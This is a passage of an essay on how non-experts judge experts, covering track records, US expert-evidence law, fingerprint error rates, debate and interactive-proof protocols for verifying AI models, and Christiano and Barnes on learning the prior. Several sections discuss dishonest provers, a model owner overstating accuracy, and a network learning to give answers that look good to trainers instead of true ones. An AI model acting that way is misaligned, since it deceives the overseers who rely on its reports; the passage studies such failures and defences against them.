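Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. But to score an expert's past answers, the novice needs to know the right answers, and a novice doesn't know them. His solution is that a statement the novice can't check at one time (an esoteric statement) can become one she can check at another (an exoteric statement). He imagines someone in 2000 claiming that people in Santa Fe will see an eclipse on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 could only have guessed whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to repair an air conditioner can tell when it is running again. A person who repeatedly gets such claims right in advance must have some way of knowing, even if nobody else understands how.

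The strength of this evidence depends on how well a guesser would have done. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of answering ten yes-or-no questions correctly in a row, while someone tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so a perfect run has a likelihood ratio of about 357. A correct answer is stronger evidence when the question has many possible answers. Goldman's example is landing a spaceship on the moon, which can fail in countless ways, so even one success is unlikely to be luck. The novice also needs to know how many others tried and failed. Among 1,000 people tossing coins, about one will get all ten right, and a party could call only that person as a witness and present the perfect record as evidence of expertise, though opposing counsel can at least ask how the party found her.

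This kind of test works as well on tacit knowledge as on any other kind, because the expert doesn't have to give reasons. The organizer could ask the colleague to mark each of the next forty plans as likely to fail or likely to succeed, go ahead with all of them, and compare her predictions with the outcomes. If she predicts failure for 80% of the plans that fail and 20% of those that succeed, her predictions of failure have a likelihood ratio of 4, though forty plans would establish this only roughly. The organizer could also use the recorded failure rate as a prior for similar plans.

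The test takes years and requires the organizer to run plans that an experienced person expects to fail. It also depends on a reference class, the set of similar cases from which a record is taken. The experienced person's success with academic conferences may mean little for a trade fair, and someone has to decide before the results are in which plans count. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot go out and gather a witness's track record. He suggests that a few experts with proven records can vouch for others, particularly those they have trained, so a novice doesn't need to see everyone's record.

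### Whether it takes an expert to choose an expert

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy accepts that these criteria are sensible and that people use them, but argues that nobody can use them to settle a serious dispute without already having some of the expertise in question.

Levy goes through them one by one. A skilled debater in the pay of an industry will outshine a scientist who isn't used to debating. Climate sceptics accept that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. A novice can't easily tell whether they are right, because all scientists rely heavily on one another. A biologist may rightly accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. How much trust is healthy varies from field to field, and only an insider can judge it. Doubters have credentials too, and Levy mentions the physicist Frederick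 Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Doubters also accuse mainstream scientists of chasing grants.

An expert's track record can also be hard to judge. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. The customer can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. On larger questions, even experts can't agree on how things turned out. COVID-19 lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the disease and probably caused other harms, and researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality.

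Levy compares novices who judge experts to experts who judge fields other than their own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable about epidemics, a novice trying to decide which epidemiologist is better is unlikely to do well. He thinks people only extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its professors. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will end up trusting the wrong experts, even if they apply the same criteria just as carefully.

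The objection is convincing for agreement among experts, because working out how independent they are is a research project in itself. It is less convincing for track records. Levy grants that some track records are easy to read, but replies that the disputes they could settle don't last: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That may well be true of climate change, which people have argued about for decades, but it doesn't follow for a trial, which may depend on a witness whose accuracy nobody has ever had a reason to measure.

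Levy's example also suggests a remedy. A sceptical motorist could have an independent engineer measure a car's brake pads, then take the car to twenty garages and count how many recommend new ones. She would have to trust the engineer, so Levy is right that some trust is always needed. But measuring a brake pad is much simpler than deciding which of two mechanics is more honest, and both mechanics might accept the measurement in advance. Levy's objection still holds when nobody can set up such a test, as with lockdowns or the Getty kouros.

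Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) report in *Non experts* that nobody has systematically studied how people choose between experts in practice. But they find parallels between Goldman's list and the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people assess messages in general. According to Mercier, people give weight to a source's past performance, the majority view and whether the source has a motive to be careful.

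### Learned Hand's question

American lawyers have worried about this problem for more than a century. In a 1901 article, Learned Hand, later a prominent judge, asked how jurors could choose between two statements that each rest on experience the jurors lack. He observed that trials need experts precisely because jurors are incompetent for that task. Hand wanted a neutral panel of experts to advise the jury, though someone would then have to choose the panel. Saks (2023) calls the usual answer, that jurors can go by each expert's credibility, "more of an illusion than a solution".

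Jurors do try to judge the content of expert testimony. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes research on fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only 5.8% of the 257 questions they asked experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. The researchers took this as a sign of serious engagement, and it surely is. But causation is usually the esoteric part of an expert's evidence, and the jurors may have neglected the exoteric part, which they were better able to assess.

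An opponent can make a large difference. Hans reports that Richard Lempert examined thirteen complex trials and found eleven of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert told jurors that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to say that the disease's course varies, and the jury compensated every plaintiff as if each would become as ill as the worst affected.

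Courts have responded mainly by letting trial judges keep unreliable experts away from the jury. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether an expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether others in the field accept it.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) applied this to an electrician who had worked with transformer oil containing toxic chemicals called PCBs and had developed lung cancer. According to LSU's *Evidentiary rulings under Daubert standard are to be reviewed*, he smoked and had a family history of cancer, so he claimed that the PCBs had "promoted" the disease. His experts relied on four studies, according to the official summary on FindLaw. In two, the researchers were unwilling to suggest a link between PCBs and lung cancer. The third concerned a particular mineral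 oil, and the fourth concerned workers exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The Supreme Court ruled that a trial judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it". The judge in this case could compare the opinion with the studies behind it, which may not be possible when an expert relies on experience.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd., et al., Petitioners v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999) dealt with such an expert. A tyre on Carmichael's minivan had burst, and one passenger died in the accident. Dennis Carlson, who had worked for Michelin for ten years, examined the tyre by eye and touch and blamed a defect. He reasoned that underinflation or overloading normally leaves at least two of four signs, such as extra wear on the tyre's shoulder, so a tyre with fewer than two probably failed because of a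 defect. This tyre showed all four to a limited degree, but Carlson judged none of them significant.

That judgment looks unarguable. When the lawyers asked how he distinguished a misused tyre from one that merely looked misused, Carlson repeatedly said that his method was subjective. But other questions exposed reasons to doubt it. He could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that a trial judge could reasonably wonder how someone who could not estimate mileage from the tread could interpret tiny differences in wear. Carlson also said that he would ideally look at many similar tyres to interpret one of the signs, but he had not done so.

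The lawyers did not need to follow Carlson's reasoning. They asked him an easier question that the same skill should have let him answer, and he couldn't. This counts against the limit argument's third premise, because cross-examination gave the court reason to doubt a skill that Carlson could not describe. But it still did not give the court a step it could check, and such questions might embarrass a good expert too.

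The Court held that trial judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert. For a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, it suggested asking whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. For an engineer whose method rests on experience, it suggested asking how often the method has produced wrong results. The question about errors is more useful because, as the Court itself remarked, general acceptance proves little in a field like astrology, where the practitioners may all accept the same mistaken principles. A court could learn more about the perfume tester from a blind test with unlabelled bottles than from other testers' opinions of the tester's preparation.

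### Rule 702 and its amendment

*Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023) requires a party to show, before its expert may testify, that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on enough facts and a reliable method, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of that method. In notes added in 2000, the drafting committee accepted that experience alone can be enough. But it said that a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, because a judge should not simply take the expert's word.

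An expert's track record is a better basis for judging her than her explanation of her reasoning. The neonatal nurses who at first could not say how they recognized infections might have failed a requirement to explain their reasoning, while a witness might have met it with a plausible but false account, like that of the shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings. The committee observed that courts seldom reject expert testimony, so many witnesses of both kinds probably reach the jury.

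The rule might have come much closer to requiring a test. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that Eric Lander asked in 2016 whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach scientific standards in a note. Lander co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which was then reviewing forensic methods such as the comparison of fingerprints and bullets. The committee could not do this, but Capra drafted a separate rule with Lander's help. It would have required a forensic witness to show, from empirical studies, that the method was accurate and that she personally could apply it reliably.

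The committee rejected the draft. Members asked how to define "forensic", how the new rule would fit with the old one and why it should single out one group of experts. The amendment that took effect in December 2023 makes two smaller changes. It states in the rule itself that the party calling the expert must show that the requirements are more likely than not met, because many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. It also focuses the judge on whether the opinion claims more than the method can support. The accompanying note advises forensic experts with subjective methods not to claim complete certainty, and says the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

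### Testing fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners are experts whose accuracy others can measure without following their reasoning. An examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clear one and decides by eye whether the same finger made both. Researchers can give her pairs of prints whose sources they know and count her mistakes.

Bradford Ulery and colleagues did this in 2011 with 169 examiners, each of whom compared about 100 pairs. Igor Pacheco and colleagues published a test of 109 examiners for the Miami-Dade police in 2014. In 2016 the President's Council calculated false-match rates for both, leaving out the pairs on which examiners reached no conclusion. The last two rows of the table apply the results to the two judges who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10. They assume that the disputed claim is that the suspect left the print, and that examiners recognize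 every true match.

| | Ulery and colleagues | Pacheco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False matches among firm conclusions about prints from different fingers | 6 of 3,628 | 42 of 995 |
| Rate | 1 in 604 | 1 in 24 |
| Upper limit, allowing for chance | 1 in 306 | 1 in 18 |
| First judge's probability after a reported match | 38% | 2% |
| Second judge's probability after a reported match | 98% | 71% |

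Even with the better figures, a reported match leaves the sceptical judge thinking that the suspect probably did not leave the print.

The two rates differ by a factor of 25, and clerical errors may explain part of the gap. Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of the 42 false matches could have been clerical errors, and without those the rate falls to 1 in 137. Leaving them out is debatable, since a clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison. Examiners missed true matches much more often than they reported false ones. In the 2011 study, they wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that did match, and 85% of examiners made at least one such mistake.

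Critics have several reasons to doubt that these rates apply to a particular case. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were taking a test. The researchers chose the prints, which may have been easier or harder than those in ordinary casework. Examiners could decline to decide about a difficult pair, and someone who does this more often in a test than at work will have a misleadingly low error rate. Finally, five of the 169 examiners made all six false matches in the 2011 study, so the average is a poor guide to the accuracy of the one person giving evidence. Capra's rejected rule would have required evidence of that person's own proficiency.

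The tests also leave out what examiners may know about a case. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police traced the print to someone else. The FBI examiners who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, as in Goldman's example of the guru. In the 2011 study, by contrast, a second examiner working independently would have caught every false match.

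Two years after the Mayfield case, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework. The researchers told them the prints were the mistaken Mayfield pair, and four of the five changed their minds.

Even a sound error rate may not influence a jury much. Hans describes an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which an expert for the defence challenged fingerprint evidence. Mock jurors largely discounted the prosecution's evidence if this expert said the prints did not match, or that the crime-scene print was too poor to judge. They gave less weight to the expert's testimony that examiners make a substantial number of errors. Yet the error rate came from pairs of prints with known answers, whereas the contrary opinion was another judgment by eye, from a witness whose accuracy the jurors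 did not know.

Researchers can prepare as many pairs of fingerprints as they like, because they know whose finger made each one, but they can't set up a group of business partners to see which of them will forge a signature. Courts also apply these standards only to witnesses, not to a juror's own beliefs.

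## Testing opaque knowledge against outcomes with rival provers

The researchers who tested fingerprint examiners had no stake in the results, but when a company sells an AI model, or each side in a dispute brings its own forecaster, the parties themselves may be the only people with the time and data to run such a test. Computer scientists have worked out how a judge can still get a trustworthy score from them. Their work is the strongest formal reply to the limit argument, because the parties dispute how often a predictor is right and nobody has to explain how it works.

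Debate theory calls a party a prover if it can find out more than the judge and wants the judge to accept a claim. Most of this theory assumes that the provers' advantage is computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to lie in facts it has learned about the world. If so, much of what a judge needs to verify will be more like the conference colleague's twenty years of experience than a long calculation.

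### One prover and a few known answers

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked how a customer could check a model without repeating the work of building it. If the model is wrong on 15% of cases, the customer can estimate that rate from a modest number of cases labelled with the correct answer. Judging whether 15% is good is much harder, because it depends on how difficult the problem is. The customer would need to know the lowest error rate that a model of that type could achieve, and finding it normally takes far more labelled cases.

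In their simplest protocol, the seller supplies most of the labels.

1. The judge draws a large number of cases without answers and mixes in a few whose answers it already knows.
2. The prover, who cannot tell which are which, supplies an answer for every case.
3. The judge rejects everything if the prover gets a known case wrong.
4. Otherwise, the judge uses all the answers to find the best model.

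If the prover falsifies 1% of the answers, checking 299 known cases will expose it at least 95% of the time. The conference organizer needed the same number of random checks for a schedule with 100 requirements. A prover that falsifies fewer answers may go undetected, so the judge must choose models by a method that tolerates a little bad data. To get within ε of the best achievable error rate, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε labelled cases. Without a prover, it would need at least on the order of 1/ε², and more for a complicated family of models.

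The judge needs fewer answers, but it may still have to draw many cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies a model owner who wants to certify a single figure, such as an accuracy rate. To detect a discrepancy of *g*, the judge has to score the model on only about 1/*g* cases, but it generally has to draw about 1/*g*² fresh ones. The judge can avoid this if both sides generate artificial cases from a shared random seed, but then the figure describes the model's accuracy on artificial cases.

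Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a family of models for which checking with a prover's help takes nearly as many cases as learning from scratch. In the hardest situation, the correct answer is always yes, and every model wrongly labels half of the possible cases no. The best model is the one whose mistakes fall on cases that seldom arise, so the judge must learn which cases are rare. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, reports that with a single prover, the number of random cases the judge needs always grows at least as fast as the square root of the family's complexity. By contrast, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, show that a constant number of *labelled* cases is enough for any family if the honest prover can do unlimited work.

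### Two provers who check each other

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, add a second prover. The judge has to choose the more accurate of two models, and we can think of each prover as promoting one of them. At least one prover is honest, but the judge doesn't know which.

1. The judge draws a random set of cases and sends them to both provers.
2. For each case, both provers report what each model predicts and what the correct answer is.
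3. If their reports ever differ, the judge picks one disputed value and looks it up.
4. The judge then believes the prover who was right about that value and ignores the other.
5. The judge chooses the model with fewer errors.

Because one of the provers is honest, any value they agree on must be true. If they disagree on a value, the judge can look it up to find out which one is lying. The judge therefore has to look up at most one value, however many cases it draws.

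Suppose the organizer wants to know whether to rely on the colleague's instinct or a consultant's checklist. An archive holds the records of 2,000 past conferences, but checking whether a single conference succeeded takes a day. The organizer picks 400 of the original plans at random, and the colleague and the consultant each predict whether each plan led to a successful conference. Alice represents the colleague and Bob represents the consultant, and both have studied the archive.

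The two forecasters make the same prediction about 300 of the plans, so those plans can't show which forecaster is better. On each of the other 100, exactly one forecaster is right. Alice reports that the colleague was right on 66 of these and the consultant on 34. Bob reports 26 for the colleague and 74 for the consultant. Alice and Bob disagree about the outcomes of 40 conferences, so the organizer picks one of the 40, spends a day with the papers, and finds that Alice reported it correctly. If one of the two is honest, it must be Alice, and the organizer can accept her reports on the other 39. If the forecasters were equally good, the colleague would be right on at least 66 of the 100 less than once in a thousand tries.

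Bob has had every opportunity to attack the colleague's record, even though she has explained nothing. Even if the limit argument's third premise is right and adversarial protocols test only what the parties can set out, her predictions give the parties enough to argue about.

The organizer could reach the wrong answer if both advocates were lying. Alice might have told the truth about the conference the organizer looked up and lied about a dozen others. Canetti and colleagues suggest a remedy for provers who are competitors. At the end, the judge asks the losing prover to point out a false report by the winner and looks up that one too. With this extra check, the organizer spends two days in the archive.

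The table compares the work needed to choose between two models whose error rates differ by one percentage point. The figures are orders of magnitude.

| Help available | Cases the judge draws | Answers the judge must obtain independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One prover | 10,000 | 100 |
| Two provers, one of them honest | 10,000 | 1 |

The same procedure works for any calculation based on reported outcomes, so it can also test the priors of the two judges who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10. Suppose that rival advocates report whether each of 100 past claims of the kind in dispute was true. The judges could have argued indefinitely about how common true claims are, but now they can get an answer by looking up one claim on which the advocates differ. If five of the 100 were true, that result is about 800,000 times more probable under the second judge's prior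 than under the first's. If none were true, the result is about 12,000 times more probable under the first judge's prior.

### Choosing between two models that are seldom wrong

Drawing cases at random is of little use when both models are very accurate. Suppose one model errs once in a million cases and the other twice, never on the same case. They disagree on about three cases in a million, so the judge would have to draw roughly 17 million cases to find 50 disagreements. Fifty would nearly always be enough to identify the less accurate model, which is wrong in two-thirds of them on average.

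Canetti and colleagues have the provers find the cases where their models disagree. These cases must be a fair sample, but a dishonest prover would offer only those that favour its own model. We can picture the disagreements laid end to end along a ruler, each with a length proportional to how often it arises. To sample fairly, the judge names a random point on the ruler, and the provers say which case lies there.

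To check the answer, the judge needs to know the total length of all the disagreements before that case. The provers settle this total the way Alice and Bob settled the count of primes, by halving the set of cases in dispute until they reach one that the judge can look up. If 40 yes-or-no answers describe each case, there are about a trillion possible cases, but the halving takes only 40 rounds.

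The judge then chooses the model with fewer errors on the sample. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. This holds for any ε above zero, but a smaller ε requires a larger sample. If ε is 0.5 and the better model errs once in a million cases, the chosen one errs at most 1.5 times in a million. The provers can answer nearly all of the judge's questions, so the judge still has to look up only one value.

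This guarantee applies to zero-one loss, which counts every error equally. When some errors are worse than others, as when a model predicts a price, one very large error might outweigh all the rest. The judge therefore samples a case more often if the two predictions are further apart. The guarantee is weaker here, since the chosen model's average error may be up to 3 + ε times that of the better model.

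### What the judge needs

These results depend on four conditions, and each of them comes down to an ordinary question about a dispute.

The method assumes that at least one party will tell the truth about outcomes. If the archive wrongly listed a conference as a success and both advocates copied the entry, they would agree and the organizer would never check it. The method catches lies that one side has an interest in exposing, but not mistakes that both sides share. Canetti and colleagues think their guarantees often hold when both provers are trying to win. They note that a business already uses an earlier protocol of this kind, for checking computations, to encourage competing providers to be truthful.

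Letting the judge look up the answer to any case it chooses is much more useful than giving it the answers to whichever cases happen to turn up. Suppose two diagnostic models agree about everyone except patients with a rare condition, who make up 1 in 1,000, and one prover lies about how those patients fare. A judge that can order a test for one such patient will catch the lie immediately, but a judge that has to wait for patients to arrive needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one with the condition. Canetti and colleagues prove that a judge that receives only randomly drawn cases with their answers can't avoid this problem. Even with two provers to help, it needs on the order of 1/η cases to get within η of the better model's error rate.

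The answer also has to be the same whoever looks it up. This is a problem when the ground truth is a human opinion, such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow the prover and the judge to score cases differently, but their protocol can then detect only discrepancies of more than twice the average difference between the two sets of scores. If the prover and the judge give opposite verdicts on 2% of cases and agree on the rest, a model owner could exaggerate the model's accuracy by up to four percentage points without reliably being caught.

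Lechner and colleagues found that a judge's errors can do even more damage when debaters have to learn from its verdicts. They constructed problems that debaters can learn with at most 20 mistakes if the judge is always right, but five wrong verdicts force them to make on the order of 100. They also found problems that debaters can learn only by cooperating, so opposing each other is not always the best way to learn what the judge knows.

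Not everyone may know how often each type of case arises, and this can determine whose predictions are better. Suppose the colleague is wrong about 10% of academic conferences and 40% of trade fairs, while the consultant is wrong about 25% of each. The colleague is better only if more than half of future events will be academic, and looking up old conferences cannot settle that. Canetti and colleagues prove that a judge who can look up any answer, but can learn how common different cases are only by drawing them at random, again needs on the order of 1/η cases.

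Finally, the method may require more work than the parties can do. In the simplest version, the provers only report on the cases the judge has drawn. But to find every disagreement between two very accurate models, they may have to go through all trillion possible cases. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method avoids this, assuming that certain problems in logic are as hard as computer scientists believe. The work is manageable when each model depends on only a few known features. If each uses five, the provers need to try at most 1,024 combinations.

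A bank comparing two ways of predicting which borrowers will default could meet all four conditions, as could a laboratory comparing two fingerprint examiners. But the forecasters who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 could not learn the answer in time to use it. Other disputes, such as one over whether to trust a particular business partner, seem to have no past cases because nobody has faced that exact choice before.

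### Which cases count as similar

Every event is unique if described in enough detail, so a judge who uses past cases has to decide which ones are similar enough. This is the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and the records do not determine which class to use.

In 1991 customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried in total. The trial judge multiplied 427 by eight, but the appeal court rejected this estimate. Prosecutors then produced figures for 117 other Nigerians caught swallowing heroin at the same airport in roughly the same period, and a statistician used them to estimate the amounts on the earlier trips.

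Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. The philosophers Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson pointed out that the court could have asked how much heroin the bridge's toll collectors usually smuggle, which is presumably close to none. The only reason to reject that comparison is the prior belief that a smuggler's day job has little to do with how much he can swallow. Other choices are harder to dismiss. Smugglers who get caught may carry more than those who don't, and a first trip may differ from a seventh. Narrowing the class to Shonubi's own trips would make the cases as similar as possible, but only one of those trips had left a record. The appeal court eventually insisted on evidence specific to Shonubi and counted only the 427 grams.

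Refereed learning does not solve this problem, because the judge has to specify the distribution of cases, which is a reference class with a frequency for each member, before the provers can report anything. Two judges with different background knowledge may specify different distributions and get opposite answers, even if the protocol works perfectly both times. A prior can therefore still affect the result through the choice of cases, even after the protocol has removed it from the scoring.

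The parties can at least find out whether the choice of reference class matters. Alice and Bob could score both forecasters on academic conferences, on trade fairs and on several mixtures of the two. If the same forecaster wins every time, the organizer doesn't need to decide which class is right. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a related method for people who use someone else's model. A developer publishes a model with a certificate, and each user checks it against a small sample from their own setting. If the certificate passes, the result is very probably valid for that setting, even if the developer's data came from somewhere quite different. Each user can then choose their own reference class but still needs some cases from it, and there were none for Shonubi's earlier trips.

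### Seed questions

People who need an expert's opinion on an unanswerable question can still ask her questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke built a method around this in the 1980s and early 1990s. It is a practical form of scoring a predictor against outcomes, and governments and companies have since used it to assess risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

Each expert answers the study's main questions and a set of seed questions from the same field. The person running the study knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. The experts give three numbers for each quantity. If asked how many people attended a conference, the colleague might say 180, 250 and 400, meaning that there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 180, an even chance that it is below 250, and a 5% chance that it is above 400.

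If an expert's ranges are accurate, roughly one answer in 20 seed questions should fall below her range, one above it, and the rest inside, split evenly around her middle figure. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least as badly as she did. An expert who fits the expected pattern exactly scores 1. If three answers fall below her range and three above, with the others evenly split, she scores about 0.1. If six fall below and six above, she scores about one in a million. The method also gives a higher score for narrower ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a very wide range, such as zero to a million for attendance. It multiplies the two scores to produce a weight, and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

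With equally narrow ranges, the three experts in this example would receive about 91%, 9% and almost none of the weight. A confident manner affects an expert's weight only by leading the expert to give ranges that are too narrow.

The method is only useful if experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the other questions. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that many evaluations had tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he tested them on questions he had held back, he found no clear advantage over giving every expert equal weight. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on 33 studies. They repeatedly set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 1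 in 1,500.

The weighted forecasts won because they were much more precise. On the held-back questions, they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted forecasts, whose wide ranges were more likely to contain the answer. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

These tests also compare seed questions with other seed questions, so they show that an expert's performance carries over between questions that the same researchers chose from the same field, usually about things that had already happened. The question that matters may be about the next fifty years, and nobody can score the experts' answers to it until the outcome is known. Judging whether the seed questions are similar enough to it raises the reference class problem again.

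However, rival parties can argue about that choice, which they could not do with the expert's intuition. The lawyers who asked the tyre expert Dennis Carlson how far the tyre had travelled came close to asking a seed question, but they asked only one, and nobody had established the answer. A more systematic test could have each side nominate fifty tyres with known histories and the judge draw twenty at random from the combined list before Carlson saw any of them. Each side would want to nominate tyres that suited its case, but it would have to explain to the judge why they resembled the one that burst.

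## Letting people supply the prior instead of the machine

Testing Carlson on fifty tyres with known histories would show how often he was right but not how he decided, and his score would mean little for a tyre unlike any in the test. AI developers have the same difficulty. They can score a neural network on questions they know the answers to, but they also want to use it on questions whose answers nobody can check, where it may follow a rule they would have rejected if they had seen it.

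In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed a way round this, called learning the prior, which would use people's prior in place of the network's. A network's prior is its tendency, set by its design and training, to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains why Christiano saw this as a safety problem. A network might learn to give true answers or to give whatever answers look best to the people training it, and those people can't tell which rule it has learned on questions they can't check. The second rule may be simpler, because it involves only what people can verify, so the network's prior may favour it.

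### Huskies on snow

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation*, gave a simpler version of the idea. In her example, people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs by breed. They have one set of photographs, *D*, with the correct labels, and another, *D*′, without labels. Every husky in *D* happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in *D*′ are on grass.

Two rules fit *D* equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. A network could easily learn the second rule and then fail on photographs taken on grass. Even people who had never heard of huskies would find that rule absurd.

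Barnes calls the written instructions *z*. The aim is to find the *z* with the highest score, where

score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Both probabilities come from people. *P*(*z*) is how probable they think the instructions are before seeing *D*. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label *y* when they look at photograph *x* and assume the instructions are true. The sum covers every photograph in *D*. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule with a human prior.

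Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give the wolf rule a probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in a million. There are 100 photographs, and under either rule people give each correct label a probability of 90%. All logarithms are natural.

| | Wolf rule | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the human prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Sum over 100 photographs | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| Score | −15.1 | −24.4 |

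Both rules fit the photographs equally well, so the wolf rule stays ahead by the human prior's 10,000 to 1. If the snow rule predicted slightly better, leading people to assign each correct label a probability of 92% instead of 90%, it would overtake the wolf rule after about 420 photographs.

Nobody could rate every possible *z* by hand, so Barnes has networks imitate people's ratings.

1. People compare pairs of candidate instructions and say which is more plausible. One network learns to predict these judgments.
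2. People say how likely a label is for a photograph, assuming that certain instructions are true. A second network learns to predict these judgments.
3. A computer searches for the *z* with the highest score. As it reaches new kinds of instructions, people supply new judgments.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of *D*′. A third network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

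People consider only one photograph at a time, so *D* can be far too large for anyone to study. The third network only has to imitate people on photographs from the same collection as its training sample. People, not the network, decide how the lessons from *D* apply to a husky on grass.

This guards against learning the wrong rule but does much less to prevent rare failures. Suppose the third network learns from 1,000 human answers and then gives 10,000 of its own. If it gives a disastrous answer an average of once in 10,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that training will reveal nothing and a 63% chance of at least one disaster afterwards.

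### Giving an opponent something to attack

Barnes objected that a debate judge can't go through the training data every time a debater cites a learned heuristic. With imitative generalisation, a computer goes through the data once, before any debate, and puts the lessons into *z*.

If the organizer applies this to the archive of 2,000 past conferences, the search might produce a few pages that include the sentence "events spread over two buildings usually run late." An opponent could dispute that sentence, or offer a version of *z* without it and ask which version scores better.

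This directly challenges the limit argument's second premise, that some priors can't be set out as checkable steps. The colleague may never be able to explain her hunches, but the search could still find a text that lets other people predict as well as she does. Biederman and Shiffrar's instructions for sexing chicks were in effect a very short *z*, and the novices' improvement on the photographs showed its value.

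An explanation chosen this way is also harder to fake. The shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings could give any reason that sounded plausible. Here, people have to make predictions from the explanation, so one that sounds plausible but leads to bad predictions gets a low score.

But the procedure doesn't test the human prior. The husky result depended entirely on people finding one rule 10,000 times more plausible than the other, and they might struggle to justify that figure to someone who disagreed. An unarguable prior still determines the result, even though people now supply it.

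### When the text is too long to read

Christiano first imagined *z* as a few pages of forecasting methods, assumptions and estimates. Someone who has read a few pages usually predicts worse than someone who has practised for years, so Christiano also considered a *z* as large as a library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares using such a *z* to answering questions with a few hours' access to Wikipedia. To label one dog, AI debaters could cite the entries on similar breeds, and the judge could ignore the rest.

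Judging whether the whole library is plausible is much harder. If it contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only 37%. If the statements are instead either all true or all false, that chance is 99.9%. A person could therefore assess every statement correctly and still not know how probable the whole library is.

An example adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows that assessing the statements in pairs isn't enough either. It has three claims about the roll of a four-sided die: that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two of these are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A dishonest debater could quote the figures for pairs to make an impossible set of claims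 look reasonable.

There is also no obvious way to divide a library into independent sections. Geoffrey Irving pointed out in 2022 that a language model could turn "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" into "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" through a long series of small changes. Each sentence would be closely related to the next, even though the first and last are unrelated.

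The search can avoid part of this problem because it only has to compare candidates. If two libraries differ in one sentence, their relative plausibility depends on how probable each version of that sentence is, given the rest of the library. A person might be able to judge this from a few relevant passages, but someone would have to find those passages, and a dishonest debater would leave out any that weakened their case.

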